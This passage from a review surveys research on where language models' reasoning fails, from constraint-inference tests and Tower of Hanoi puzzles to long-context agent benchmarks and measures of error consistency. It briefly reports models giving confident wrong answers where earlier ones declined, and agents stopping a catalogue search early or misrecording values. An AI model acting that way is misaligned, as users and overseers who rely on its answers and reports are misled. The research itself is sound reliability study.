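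The figure for the human raters is optimistic, because their ratings also decided which scenarios stayed in the set. Scenarios they disagreed on too much were dropped or rewritten, and the same raters then judged the rewritten versions. New raters would probably agree less with the chosen answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is too small to mean much, but it suggests that the best models were about as selective as people on these questions.

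SBA also weights both kinds of error equally, though their consequences differ. Driving across the street unnecessarily wastes a little petrol, while walking to have tyres fitted means going back for the car. A developer might reasonably prefer a model that errs on the side of driving, but that bias would not make the model better at recognising when the car is needed.

### Missed constraints and apparent fixes

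Constraints that require something to be present remained the hardest. Across the ten models, pA was 0.73 for the 16 scenarios with these constraints and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the others. On the presence scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Li and colleagues collected these answers in July 2026, months after the car-wash question had spread online, so some models may have learned from discussions of it.

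Stating the constraint helped the models that had missed it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on active versions rose from 80% to 97%, while adding a clause of similar length without the constraint made almost no difference. So the model could use the constraint when the prompt included it, and its errors came mostly from failing to infer it.

Li and colleagues then tested whether models did better when told to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. They tried each instruction on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04. On the 500 prompts, listing the conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly on all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from prompts without a constraint. On prompts with a constraint, where the instruction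 was supposed to help, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Paired tests can also be graded incorrectly. When GPT-5.4 was given a note describing the constraint from the active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong. It had applied the constraint where it did not hold, which is the same mistake the test was designed to detect. Without the note, it graded every answer in the comparison correctly.

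### A broader set of trick questions

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a different trap. One question asks whether to search the web or phone the provider when the internet connection is down. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 39.7%. Questions like the one about the car wash were among the hardest, and average accuracy on them was 40%. When Tang translated the questions into Chinese, average accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, so English phrasing is not the main cause of the errors.

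The benchmark covers more kinds of mistake than the matched pairs but supports weaker conclusions about each kind. Each category has only five questions, so one question can change a model's score by 20 percentage points. The questions also have no matched versions in which the obvious answer is right, so a model that had learned to avoid obvious answers would do well without understanding the traps.

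Three of the questions received no correct answers from any model. Tang regards these as blind spots the models share, but the questions were not formally tested on people, so the cause could also be a doubtful answer key.

### What answers can reveal about mechanisms

A model could produce the car-wash curves in several ways. It might add up the evidence from distance and goal in a single calculation, or it might have competing mechanisms for distance and goal. It might also represent the fact that the car has to be at the car wash but fail to use it, which only measurements inside the model can establish. Li and colleagues therefore describe their curves as a relation between inputs and outputs, not as a circuit.

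Altered questions are better at ruling out mechanisms. If a model reliably recommends driving when someone wants tyres fitted and walking when the same person wants to compare prices, it cannot be relying on distance alone, because the distance is the same in both versions. It might still be following another narrow rule, such as recommending driving when the question contains the word "fitted". A third version could test this by adding that the car is already at the shop. If the model then recommends walking, that rule alone cannot explain its answers either.

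A right or wrong answer means little without such comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the active versions, but it also preferred the constrained action. GPT-4o's 32-point drop doesn't prove pattern matching, because many of the added clauses might have been ambiguous. An error is much stronger evidence of a narrow rule when people agree on the answer to both versions, the rule predicts which version the model will get wrong, and the error persists when the wording changes.

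## Does written step-by-step reasoning remove the limits?

Li and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step hardly improved their choices in matched pairs. But Balesni and colleagues' models, which otherwise answered two-hop questions at chance level, did well when they wrote out one intermediate name. Researchers disagree about which result is more typical.

A chain of thought may help by splitting one hard inference into many easy ones, as we would expect if single inferences are local. A model that makes each step reliably could then solve much harder problems than it can answer immediately. But the steps may themselves be patterns tied to the training data. A model might choose its next step by a narrow rule, or write two steps because its training examples had two.

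The two answers predict different failures. If the model's steps are sound, it should fail only through occasional slips, which add up in long solutions. If the model is borrowing patterns, it should also fail on short problems that need an unfamiliar step or an unfamiliar number of steps.

### Choosing the next step

Suppose Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. A solver needs the facts about Peggy, Walter and Judy to find out how many apples Judy has. The fact about Judy's mother is irrelevant, but it contains Judy's name, which also appears in the question.

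Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, used problems like this to study which facts models pick as they write a solution. They tested PaLM2, Llama2-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. When they added an irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems, PaLM2 used it in 18.4% of cases, or 57.9% if the sentence contained a name from the question. For GPT-4, the rates were 21.1% and 35.5%.

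In their main experiment, each problem needed five steps. The researchers supplied the correct steps up to some point and checked whether the model next chose the right fact or a distractor. The distractors either shared a name with the question or appeared at the start of the problem. Models chose distractors more often when more steps remained, typically more than half the time when they were far from the answer. The trend was clear in PaLM2 and GPT-4 but not in the other two models. Aoki and colleagues suggest that a model can plan only a few steps back from the answer and relies on heuristics when the answer is further away. Choosing an irrelevant fact wastes a step but does not necessarily make the final answer wrong, so the experiment measures planning rather than accuracy.

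Answer options can also steer a model's reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe and found that they often worked backwards from the answer options to justify one of them. Making the models reason first and match the result to an option afterwards reduced the problem. The models also failed more often when they reasoned for longer, though this may be partly because ambiguous questions lead to longer reasoning.

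Writing out more steps doesn't help if the model never examines the weak point. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much sources influenced four models. Sources with specious numbers had almost as much influence as sources with plausible ones, whether or not the models reasoned in writing.

Choosing the right step is even harder in search puzzles. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested five models on arithmetic, more advanced operations, tests for prime numbers and the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers. They conclude that the models carry out known algorithms well but consistently fail at the game. The claim about the game is too strong for OpenAI's o1. It averaged 90% over the four equally large groups of problems, so it must have solved at least 60% of the games even if it scored perfectly on the other three groups.

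### Training on a handful of patterns

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on strings of letters so they could control exactly what the models had seen. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and another moved the first letter to the end. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string. For example, moving the first letter of ABCD to the end gives BCDA, and replacing each letter then gives OPQN.

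The models were perfect on sequences of operations from their training data. On new sequences, they almost never got both the intermediate string and the answer right:

| Sequences in training | Sequence in the test | Right intermediate string | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–shift, shift–replace | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–shift | Shift–replace | 0% | 100% |

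In the first row, a model had practised both operations but had only seen a replacement follow an initial shift. Zhao and colleagues explain that it copied the most similar sequence from training, so its first step was right and its second wrong. In the second row, it wrote the steps in the order it had seen in training, but the answer was still right because shifting and replacing give the same result in either order. Anyone who checked only the answers in that row would have concluded that the model could follow the new instruction.

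Changes in length had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter strings right, and often added or dropped letters to reach four. Noise in the question also lowered accuracy, and inserting extra tokens usually lowered it most. These patterns held for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

The experiment shows that a model can write fluent steps without having learned to combine them freely. But its training did little to encourage this, because three of the four combinations of two operations are easy to memorise. Ordinary text contains an enormous variety of procedures. The models also recovered quickly when further training included only about 15 examples of the new kind in every 100,000. Models trained on much of the internet may rarely have gaps that so few examples can close.

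To test whether the result held for larger networks, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same tasks. On new combinations of practised operations, the models scored 8.52% and 0.01%, respectively. After training only on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems, and they scored 0% and 0.26% on three-step problems. These scores extend the result to larger networks, but they don't show how those networks reason in normal use. Fine-tuning only on two-step examples may teach a model to always write two steps, even if it could vary the number before.

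Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The formula limits how bad the test results can be, but does not imply that they must get worse. For a sequence of operations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the theorem adds no information about these cases, which matter most here.

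Other training methods can produce reasoning steps that still work on longer problems. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) took networks that keep a running summary of their input and trained them to use an external memory. On one logical task, the networks could handle graphs of 1,000 nodes, much larger than those in their training. Their training carried over much less well to larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that became the centre of a public dispute.

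### The collapse in "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without a larger disk ever resting on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this puzzle and three others because they could make each one longer without changing its rules:

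- In Checker Jumping, two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the standard model it was built on. They collected 25 solutions per puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, all the models scored close to zero.

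The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, with most of their 64,000-token allowance unused. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Including the solution method in the prompt for Hanoi and Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

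The comparison between puzzles by Shojaee and colleagues fits the sceptical answer best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but it went wrong after about four moves in River Crossing. This happened even with three pairs, when the full solution takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked solutions to larger River Crossing puzzles, but they did not have the training data to check.

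### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, appeared days after the paper. It argues that the design of the experiments caused the collapse. Its most serious charge is that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot get across with a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors.

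Another objection is that the full answer can be too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves fills a 64,000-token allowance at 12 or 13 disks. Some outputs also broke off with a remark that the model was stopping to keep the answer short. But most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine disks, which Lawsen concedes is well below the limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway.

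He also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could carry it out. Programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks, so a model could have recalled one.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, so lack of space cannot be the cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with up to eight disks and found no answer that was cut off for lack of space.

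Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials for each setting. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time so that length would not be a constraint, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model in dialogue did worse, starting at four disks. The copies mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

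The River Crossing results changed completely. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easier than it looks because two pairs can repeatedly row over and send one pair back. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued. The objection to River Crossing was right, but the 2025 models' failures on Hanoi were real.

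### Why a small error rate can look like a collapse

If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, Dziri and colleagues' limit on long problems reduces to a success probability of pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy does so 90% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

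In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model whose accuracy per move never changes would produce these results:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The third column looks much like the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues report, although the model is the same at five disks and at ten. The calculation also predicts an early first mistake. With an error rate of 1% per move, the first error comes at move 100 on average, however long the solution is. The steep fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the models lacked a general method.

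Other results show that independent slips are not the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which would happen only by chance if its error rate were constant. Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token, which removes random variation. It failed completely at eight disks, though it solved 18.2% of these puzzles with the usual randomness. Its most probable move must therefore have been wrong in many cases.

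### Errors that repeat

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured errors step by step in newer reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2. The prompt included the optimal strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. In one setting, the model received only the current position, gave one move and the resulting position, and then started afresh from there. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once.

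A system can also ask for each move several times and accept the first answer to get three votes ahead. If a model gives the right move with probability p and always the same wrong move otherwise, the right one wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

Voting turns an accuracy of 92% into 99.93%, but an accuracy of 40% into 23%. It removes occasional slips and makes consistent errors worse.

In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step with up to 12 disks, so voting works well there. In Checker Jumping, nearly all the steps were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. The results for GPT-5.2, from 50 runs each, show how much a few such steps matter:

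| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Solved with one answer per step | Solved with voting | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 pieces of each colour and nearly always with 16, but never with 15. Someone who had tested it only on 14 and 16 would reasonably have expected it to succeed on 15. Errors that accumulate over more steps cannot explain this pattern, because they would make 16 at least as hard as 15. The results look more like those of a bag of rules with gaps, even though the prompt contained a complete algorithm. The hard steps also differed between models, so the puzzle is not the main cause.

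The lookahead in the last column is Pushkin and Abbé's remedy. When repeated answers disagree, the system has the model write the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then counts votes from those solutions. A wrong move tends to cause problems a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. But if all the initial answers agree on a wrong move, the system accepts it without looking ahead.

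The performance of early 2025 reasoning models collapsed on Checker Jumping with four pieces of each colour, which takes 24 moves. GPT-5.2 reached 323 moves, a large advance, but it depended on a supplied strategy and a program that managed the steps.

Errors already in a model's text can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues (2025), whom Pushkin and Abbé cite, call this self-conditioning and attribute the decline on long tasks to it. Pushkin and Abbé found a favourable version in GPT-5.2. When the first of eight moves was right, the later ones were also very likely to be right. o4-mini showed the same effect more weakly. However, Pushkin and Abbé selected runs that had begun well, and those runs may have gone better for some other reason. Inserting a wrong move and watching what follows would be a more direct test.

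Self-conditioning matters most for work that tolerates some errors. If a model copies 100 invoices with a 1% error rate that rises to 5% after its first mistake, it still has a 37% chance of a perfect result. But if it makes one mistake, several more will probably follow. A clerk who finds a wrong invoice should check the rest of that batch especially carefully.

### Agents with a growing context

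An agent is a model that works through many rounds of using software tools, such as email or a database, and reading the results. Its context, the text it has to work from, grows with every round. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, tested how this growth affects success. They took 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a university website and emails into a spreadsheet, and varied the amount of information in the environment while the instructions stayed the same. Each model attempted 75 versions at each size, and a program checked the final result:

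| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The last column partly measures how much text each model can hold at once. Claude Opus 4.5 could hold 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek V3.2 could hold 130,000, so the system removed the oldest text when the total exceeded the model's limit.

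Compounding does not explain the rest of the decline very well. If 16 times as much information meant 16 times as many independent chances to go wrong, Claude's score would fall from 96% at 8,000 tokens to 52% at 128,000, but it fell to 34%. GPT-5.2's score would fall from 72% to below 1%, but it completed 38.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 probably failed some tasks for reasons unrelated to their size, while Claude's errors became more likely as the context grew.

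Some errors in the records of the runs look more like changes in behaviour than slips. One agent, asked to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria, fetched the first 100, found no matches, and stopped, although the shop had more than 200 products. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read.

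Letting the model write a program that called the tools raised accuracy for all four models in the table at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 rose from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 10.7% to 24.0%. A program can loop through every page of a catalogue while keeping the intermediate results out of the model's context. As in Lawsen's 15-disk example, the model writes the procedure once and a computer repeats it. More elaborate arrangements did not always help. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 34.0% to 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent software, where it often delegated work to copies of itself without giving them the tools they needed.

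### Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. This training might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might only make the model more likely to use methods it had already learned from text.

Researchers compare these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

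pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a standard model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a reasoning model has a 90% chance. Over 100 independent attempts, the standard model has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once, so the difference between the models nearly disappears. According to Shojaee and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the two kinds of model do converge in this way, and questioned whether reinforcement learning produces new reasoning patterns.

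Shojaee and colleagues found a similar result on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when both kinds of model could write the same total number of tokens. But the reasoning models did better on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 questions. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, so greater difficulty probably does not explain the larger lead. The standard models may have seen more of the older problems in training, in which case their success after many attempts is partly recall. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models also stayed ahead when the standard models used the same number of tokens on more attempts.

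These comparisons are evidence that reinforcement learning adds something, but they do not isolate its effect. The Claude comparison used one model with written reasoning switched on or off, so it measures the effect of writing the steps rather than the effect of training. Only the DeepSeek pair compares a model before and after reasoning training.

On long problems, it is also hard to tell whether training has taught a model new reasoning or made it better at selecting steps it could already produce. If training raises accuracy per step from 90% to 99% and changes nothing else, the chance of solving a 100-step problem rises from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. The original model would need roughly 26,000 attempts for an even chance of one success, so the ability would look new in any practical pass@k test, even though every step was already among the model's most likely choices.

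A better test would take the reasoning model's correct solutions and measure how likely the model was to write each step before training. If every step was already fairly likely, training mainly improved selection. Steps that the earlier model would almost never have written would be evidence that training added something new. Better selection is still a large gain for someone who asks a question once, because the standard model's 99.4% requires 100 attempts and a reliable way to recognise the right one.

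## Can failures be predicted from outside the model?

Anyone who asks a model a question only once has to decide whether to rely on the answer without running 100 attempts or looking at the model's internal values. Most people judge by how hard the question looks, because that works well with other people. For example, someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add fractions.

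### Jagged intelligence

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the way this guide fails with language models. The best models could solve complex mathematics problems, yet one had just given the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, suggests that he took the adjective from an earlier paper by Ethan Mollick and colleagues. That paper described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult.

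A language model's failures are hard to foresee because it can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks similar. Karpathy wrote that "it's not always obvious which is which", as Metz (2026) reports in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* this is not the case for AI. Unevenness alone would not make failures hard to foresee, since a pocket calculator is far more uneven than any chatbot and people can still easily predict what it cannot do.

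In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou and colleagues tested how far human judgements of difficulty can help predict a model's failures. They had people rate the difficulty of questions in five areas, including simple sums, anagrams and geography, and gave the same questions to several families of language models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which reuses the material, reports 401 questions, each worded 27 ways, and answers from 189 people in the United States and Britain.

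Human judgement of difficulty was a fair guide to the models' errors on average, since the models did better on questions that people found easy. But the researchers found no level of difficulty so low that a user could count on a right answer.

The same study found that early models often avoided questions they could not answer, while larger models with more training in following instructions gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People checking the answers often missed the errors on difficult questions, whereas an evasive reply would at least have warned them. Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 30 and gets 10 wrong, while a newer one answers 70 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 28 wrong. The newer model gets more questions right, but only 71% of the answers it gives are correct, compared with 86% for the older one. The models in the study date from 2023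 or before, so the results don't show how often current models avoid questions.

### Improbable tasks and improbable answers

How hard a task is for humans may be the wrong variable for predicting a model's failures. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy, who had earlier led the work on HANS, and his colleagues argued that researchers should instead start from what a language model is trained to do, which is to predict the next word of ordinary text. A model trained this way should do better when the task is common in text and when the right answer is itself a probable piece of text, even if neither changes the work the task requires.

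Shift ciphers are a good test because decoding a strange sentence takes the same steps as decoding a normal one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but 13% when it was an improbable one. Models also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones. For example, they were better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which is common in text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which is about as easy but very rare.

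To see how such errors could arise, suppose a model's decoding favours the correct, unusual word over a common one by 4 to 1, but the common word is ten times as likely in that position in ordinary text. The combined odds favour the common word by 10 to 4, so the model writes it. Favouring likely words usually helps, just as context helps a person read a smudged word, but it does harm when someone needs an exact copy of something odd, such as a misspelt name in a contract.

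In a 2024 follow-up, many of the same researchers tested whether reasoning models still show the effect. OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but it still did better and used fewer tokens when the answer was probable. Training for reasoning had weakened the effect but not removed it. Newer models have since replaced o1, and the effect may be even weaker in them.

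This is the best evidence that a person can foresee errors without looking inside the model, but the predictions are only about error rates. GPT-4 still decoded about one improbable message in eight, and a user who knows that a message is improbable can't predict whether it will be one of those. People outside the company that trained a model also rarely know how common a task was in the training data, so they have to guess or use another model's probabilities. The account was developed for text, and it is much less helpful for predicting which photographs a model will misread.

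### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, 18 models attempted 544 prompts that most people can answer easily (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Photographs were the main source of errors. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

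The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Unlike the paired tests of walking and driving, the variations test only whether a model keeps answering correctly.

The main score, family pass^4, extends pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on all k attempts. It requires four right answers to each of the four prompts in a family, so a single mistake in 16 answers is a failure. The researchers sampled every prompt six times, without web search or code.

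On a single attempt, the top five models were right 96 to 98% of the time. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Yet the top five all scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model solves a family at least once.

The low scores partly reflect how strict the measure is. A model that got one answer in ten wrong at random would answer all 16 questions in a family correctly only 18.5% of the time, almost exactly the weakest model's score. People would also find this hard. Four people checked every seed question, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of them answered correctly. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, well below the leading models. If their mistakes were random, they would complete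 only about 21% of families. They would do better if their mistakes clustered on a few confusing questions, as they may well have, but the exam is still poor evidence that people are more consistent than the best models.

How the researchers chose the questions matters more. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, in May or June 2026, and if a failure on it would look absurd. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions in general, since the researchers had discarded the ones that all five models always got right.

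This filter also lets in questions with nothing special about them. With five models making four attempts each, a question gets 20 answers. If every model made random errors on 3% of attempts, an ordinary question would get at least one wrong answer 46% of the time. Such questions would look easier on a later test than when the researchers chose them. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over six months, and some of that could come from this effect. The company is now offering prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, which will select new questions in much the same way.

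Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of cases and miscounted objects in 23%. This is partly because 316 of the exam's prompts (58%) include a picture, but those prompts also produced errors at about twice the rate of prompts without one. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text and symbols. Users therefore have reason to check answers that depend on counting or locating things in an image, although these results don't predict which particular images will cause errors.

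### Failures with the same average

Two models can have the same accuracy on one attempt and very different prospects of being predictable. Suppose one model slips at random on 3% of attempts, whatever the prompt. Another always fails on 3% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both are right 97% of the time. What happens over repeated attempts depends on how the errors are distributed:

| How the errors are distributed | One attempt | Four attempts at one prompt, all right | All 16 answers in a family right |
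|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips on every prompt | 97% | 88.5% | 61% |
| Certain prompts always fail, scattered over families | 97% | 97% | 88.5% |
| Certain prompts always fail, grouped in whole families | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Random slips aren't tied to a fixed set of prompts, so nobody can list them in advance. A user can still plan for them, because the error rate is known and voting over several answers removes most of them. If a model always fails on a prompt, testing that prompt once is enough to reveal the failure.

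When a model fails on a whole family of similar prompts, a tester who finds one failing prompt can expect the others to fail too. But scattered failures, such as GPT-5.2's trouble with 15 pieces in Checker Jumping, have to be found one by one.

The published scores show that the leading models' errors on Humanity's First Exam were far from random. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on one attempt, the best score of any model. If it had made errors randomly at that rate, it would have scored 70% on family pass^4. It scored 92.4%, and even the lowest of the top five models scored 80.5%.

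The same figures show how tightly Astra's errors clustered. It got 2.2% of answers wrong and failed 7.6% of families, so on average about 29% of the answers in a failed family were wrong, or between four and five out of 16. If the errors had been random, a failed family would have had only slightly more than one wrong answer. One prompt in the family may have failed every time, or all four may have failed now and then. Either way, a user who sees Astra make one of these mistakes should be suspicious of its other answers to similar questions.

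Clustering also makes average accuracy a poor guide to performance on longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates could add up until a model fails most multi-step tasks. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. If errors cluster, a workflow made up of steps the model handles well might run for far longer, while one with a single step it handles badly could fail nearly every time.

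### Consistent and inconsistent error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference directly. They used a standard result from statistics, which divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the error that comes from its answers differing between attempts. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

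For a test with only two results, the arithmetic is short. If a model passes with probability p and a pass counts as 1, then

bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), error = 1 − p

and error-incoherence is simply p. The model that slips at random on 3% of attempts scores 0.97. The one that always fails on 3% of prompts scores 0, although its average accuracy is the same.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became more inconsistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For instance, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected.

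Difficulty could have explained the link between longer reasoning and inconsistency, because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning. To control for this, the researchers divided the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual for that question. The answers with longer reasoning were substantially more inconsistent, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. A user who notices an unusually long chain of thought therefore learns little about whether the answer is wrong. But if it is wrong, asking again is more likely to produce a different answer than it would be after shorter reasoning.

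In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That inference goes well beyond the measurements. Outcomes can vary a great deal even when the aim stays the same, as when a chess player who always wants to win loses in many different ways. Most of the tests also had a known right answer, and errors on such tests are weak evidence about what a model would do if it had a harmful goal and the means to pursue it.

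Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise because the consistent part of the error has shrunk. A model that never passes a certain test has an error-incoherence of 0 there, while a better model that passes half the time has 0.5, only because it sometimes succeeds. This complicates comparisons between models of different ability, but it doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning on the same question, where accuracy hardly changed.

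Some of the inconsistency may also have been predictable. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers varied both the worked examples in the prompt and the random sampling. If a model reliably switched to a wrong answer after certain examples, the study would count this as variance, even though someone who knew which examples caused the switch could have predicted it. High error-incoherence therefore means that the question alone does not determine the error, though the question and its context together might.

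### Agents that succeed once

Whether a model's errors are consistent affects which model a company should choose. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 tasks in simulated business systems, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by its success on one attempt, at 58.31%, but second by its chance of succeeding on all 20, at 46.89%. If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, its chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts would have been about 0.002%.

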